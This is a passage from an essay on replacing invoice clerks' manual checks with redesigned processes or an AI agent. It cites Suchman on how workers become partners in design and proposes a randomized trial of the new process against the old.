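Replacing the current practice will often be best. Some of what the invoice clerks do is necessary only because the paperwork is bad, as it was in the accounting office of 1979. The company could require suppliers to send electronic invoices with an order number, and have project managers sign off finished work on their phones. If this moved 100 of the 150 unclear invoices into the routine group, it would save another nine hours of checking a month. An agent built to imitate the clerks' searches through the old files would leave the bad paperwork in place.

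Redesign has its own risks. The print shops' tracking system was also meant to make work orderly, and staff worked overtime to meet its requirements. Electronic sign-off could end the short conversations in which a project manager mentions that a contractor is about to go bankrupt. Someone who had watched the clerks would at least know that these conversations happen and could ask what should replace them.

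The clerks may also have reason not to help. The company could use a list of their unstated checks to design oversight, but it could just as easily use the list to work out how many clerks it can do without. Dourish cites Suchman, who compared the usable accounts of workers that designers want from ethnographers to the accounts of local peoples that colonial administrators once wanted from anthropologists. Suchman proposed instead that ethnographers bring workers and designers together as partners. In the invoice office, the clerks would help decide which checks to keep, and would know before the observation starts what the company will do with the hours it saves.

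The company could then try the redesigned process with half of its suppliers, chosen at random, and keep the old one for the rest. After a few months, it could compare the two on duplicate payments, fraud, late payments and staff hours, including those of warehouse staff and project managers. It should also ask suppliers how much work each process takes them, since the new one might save the accounts office time by giving suppliers more forms to fill in.
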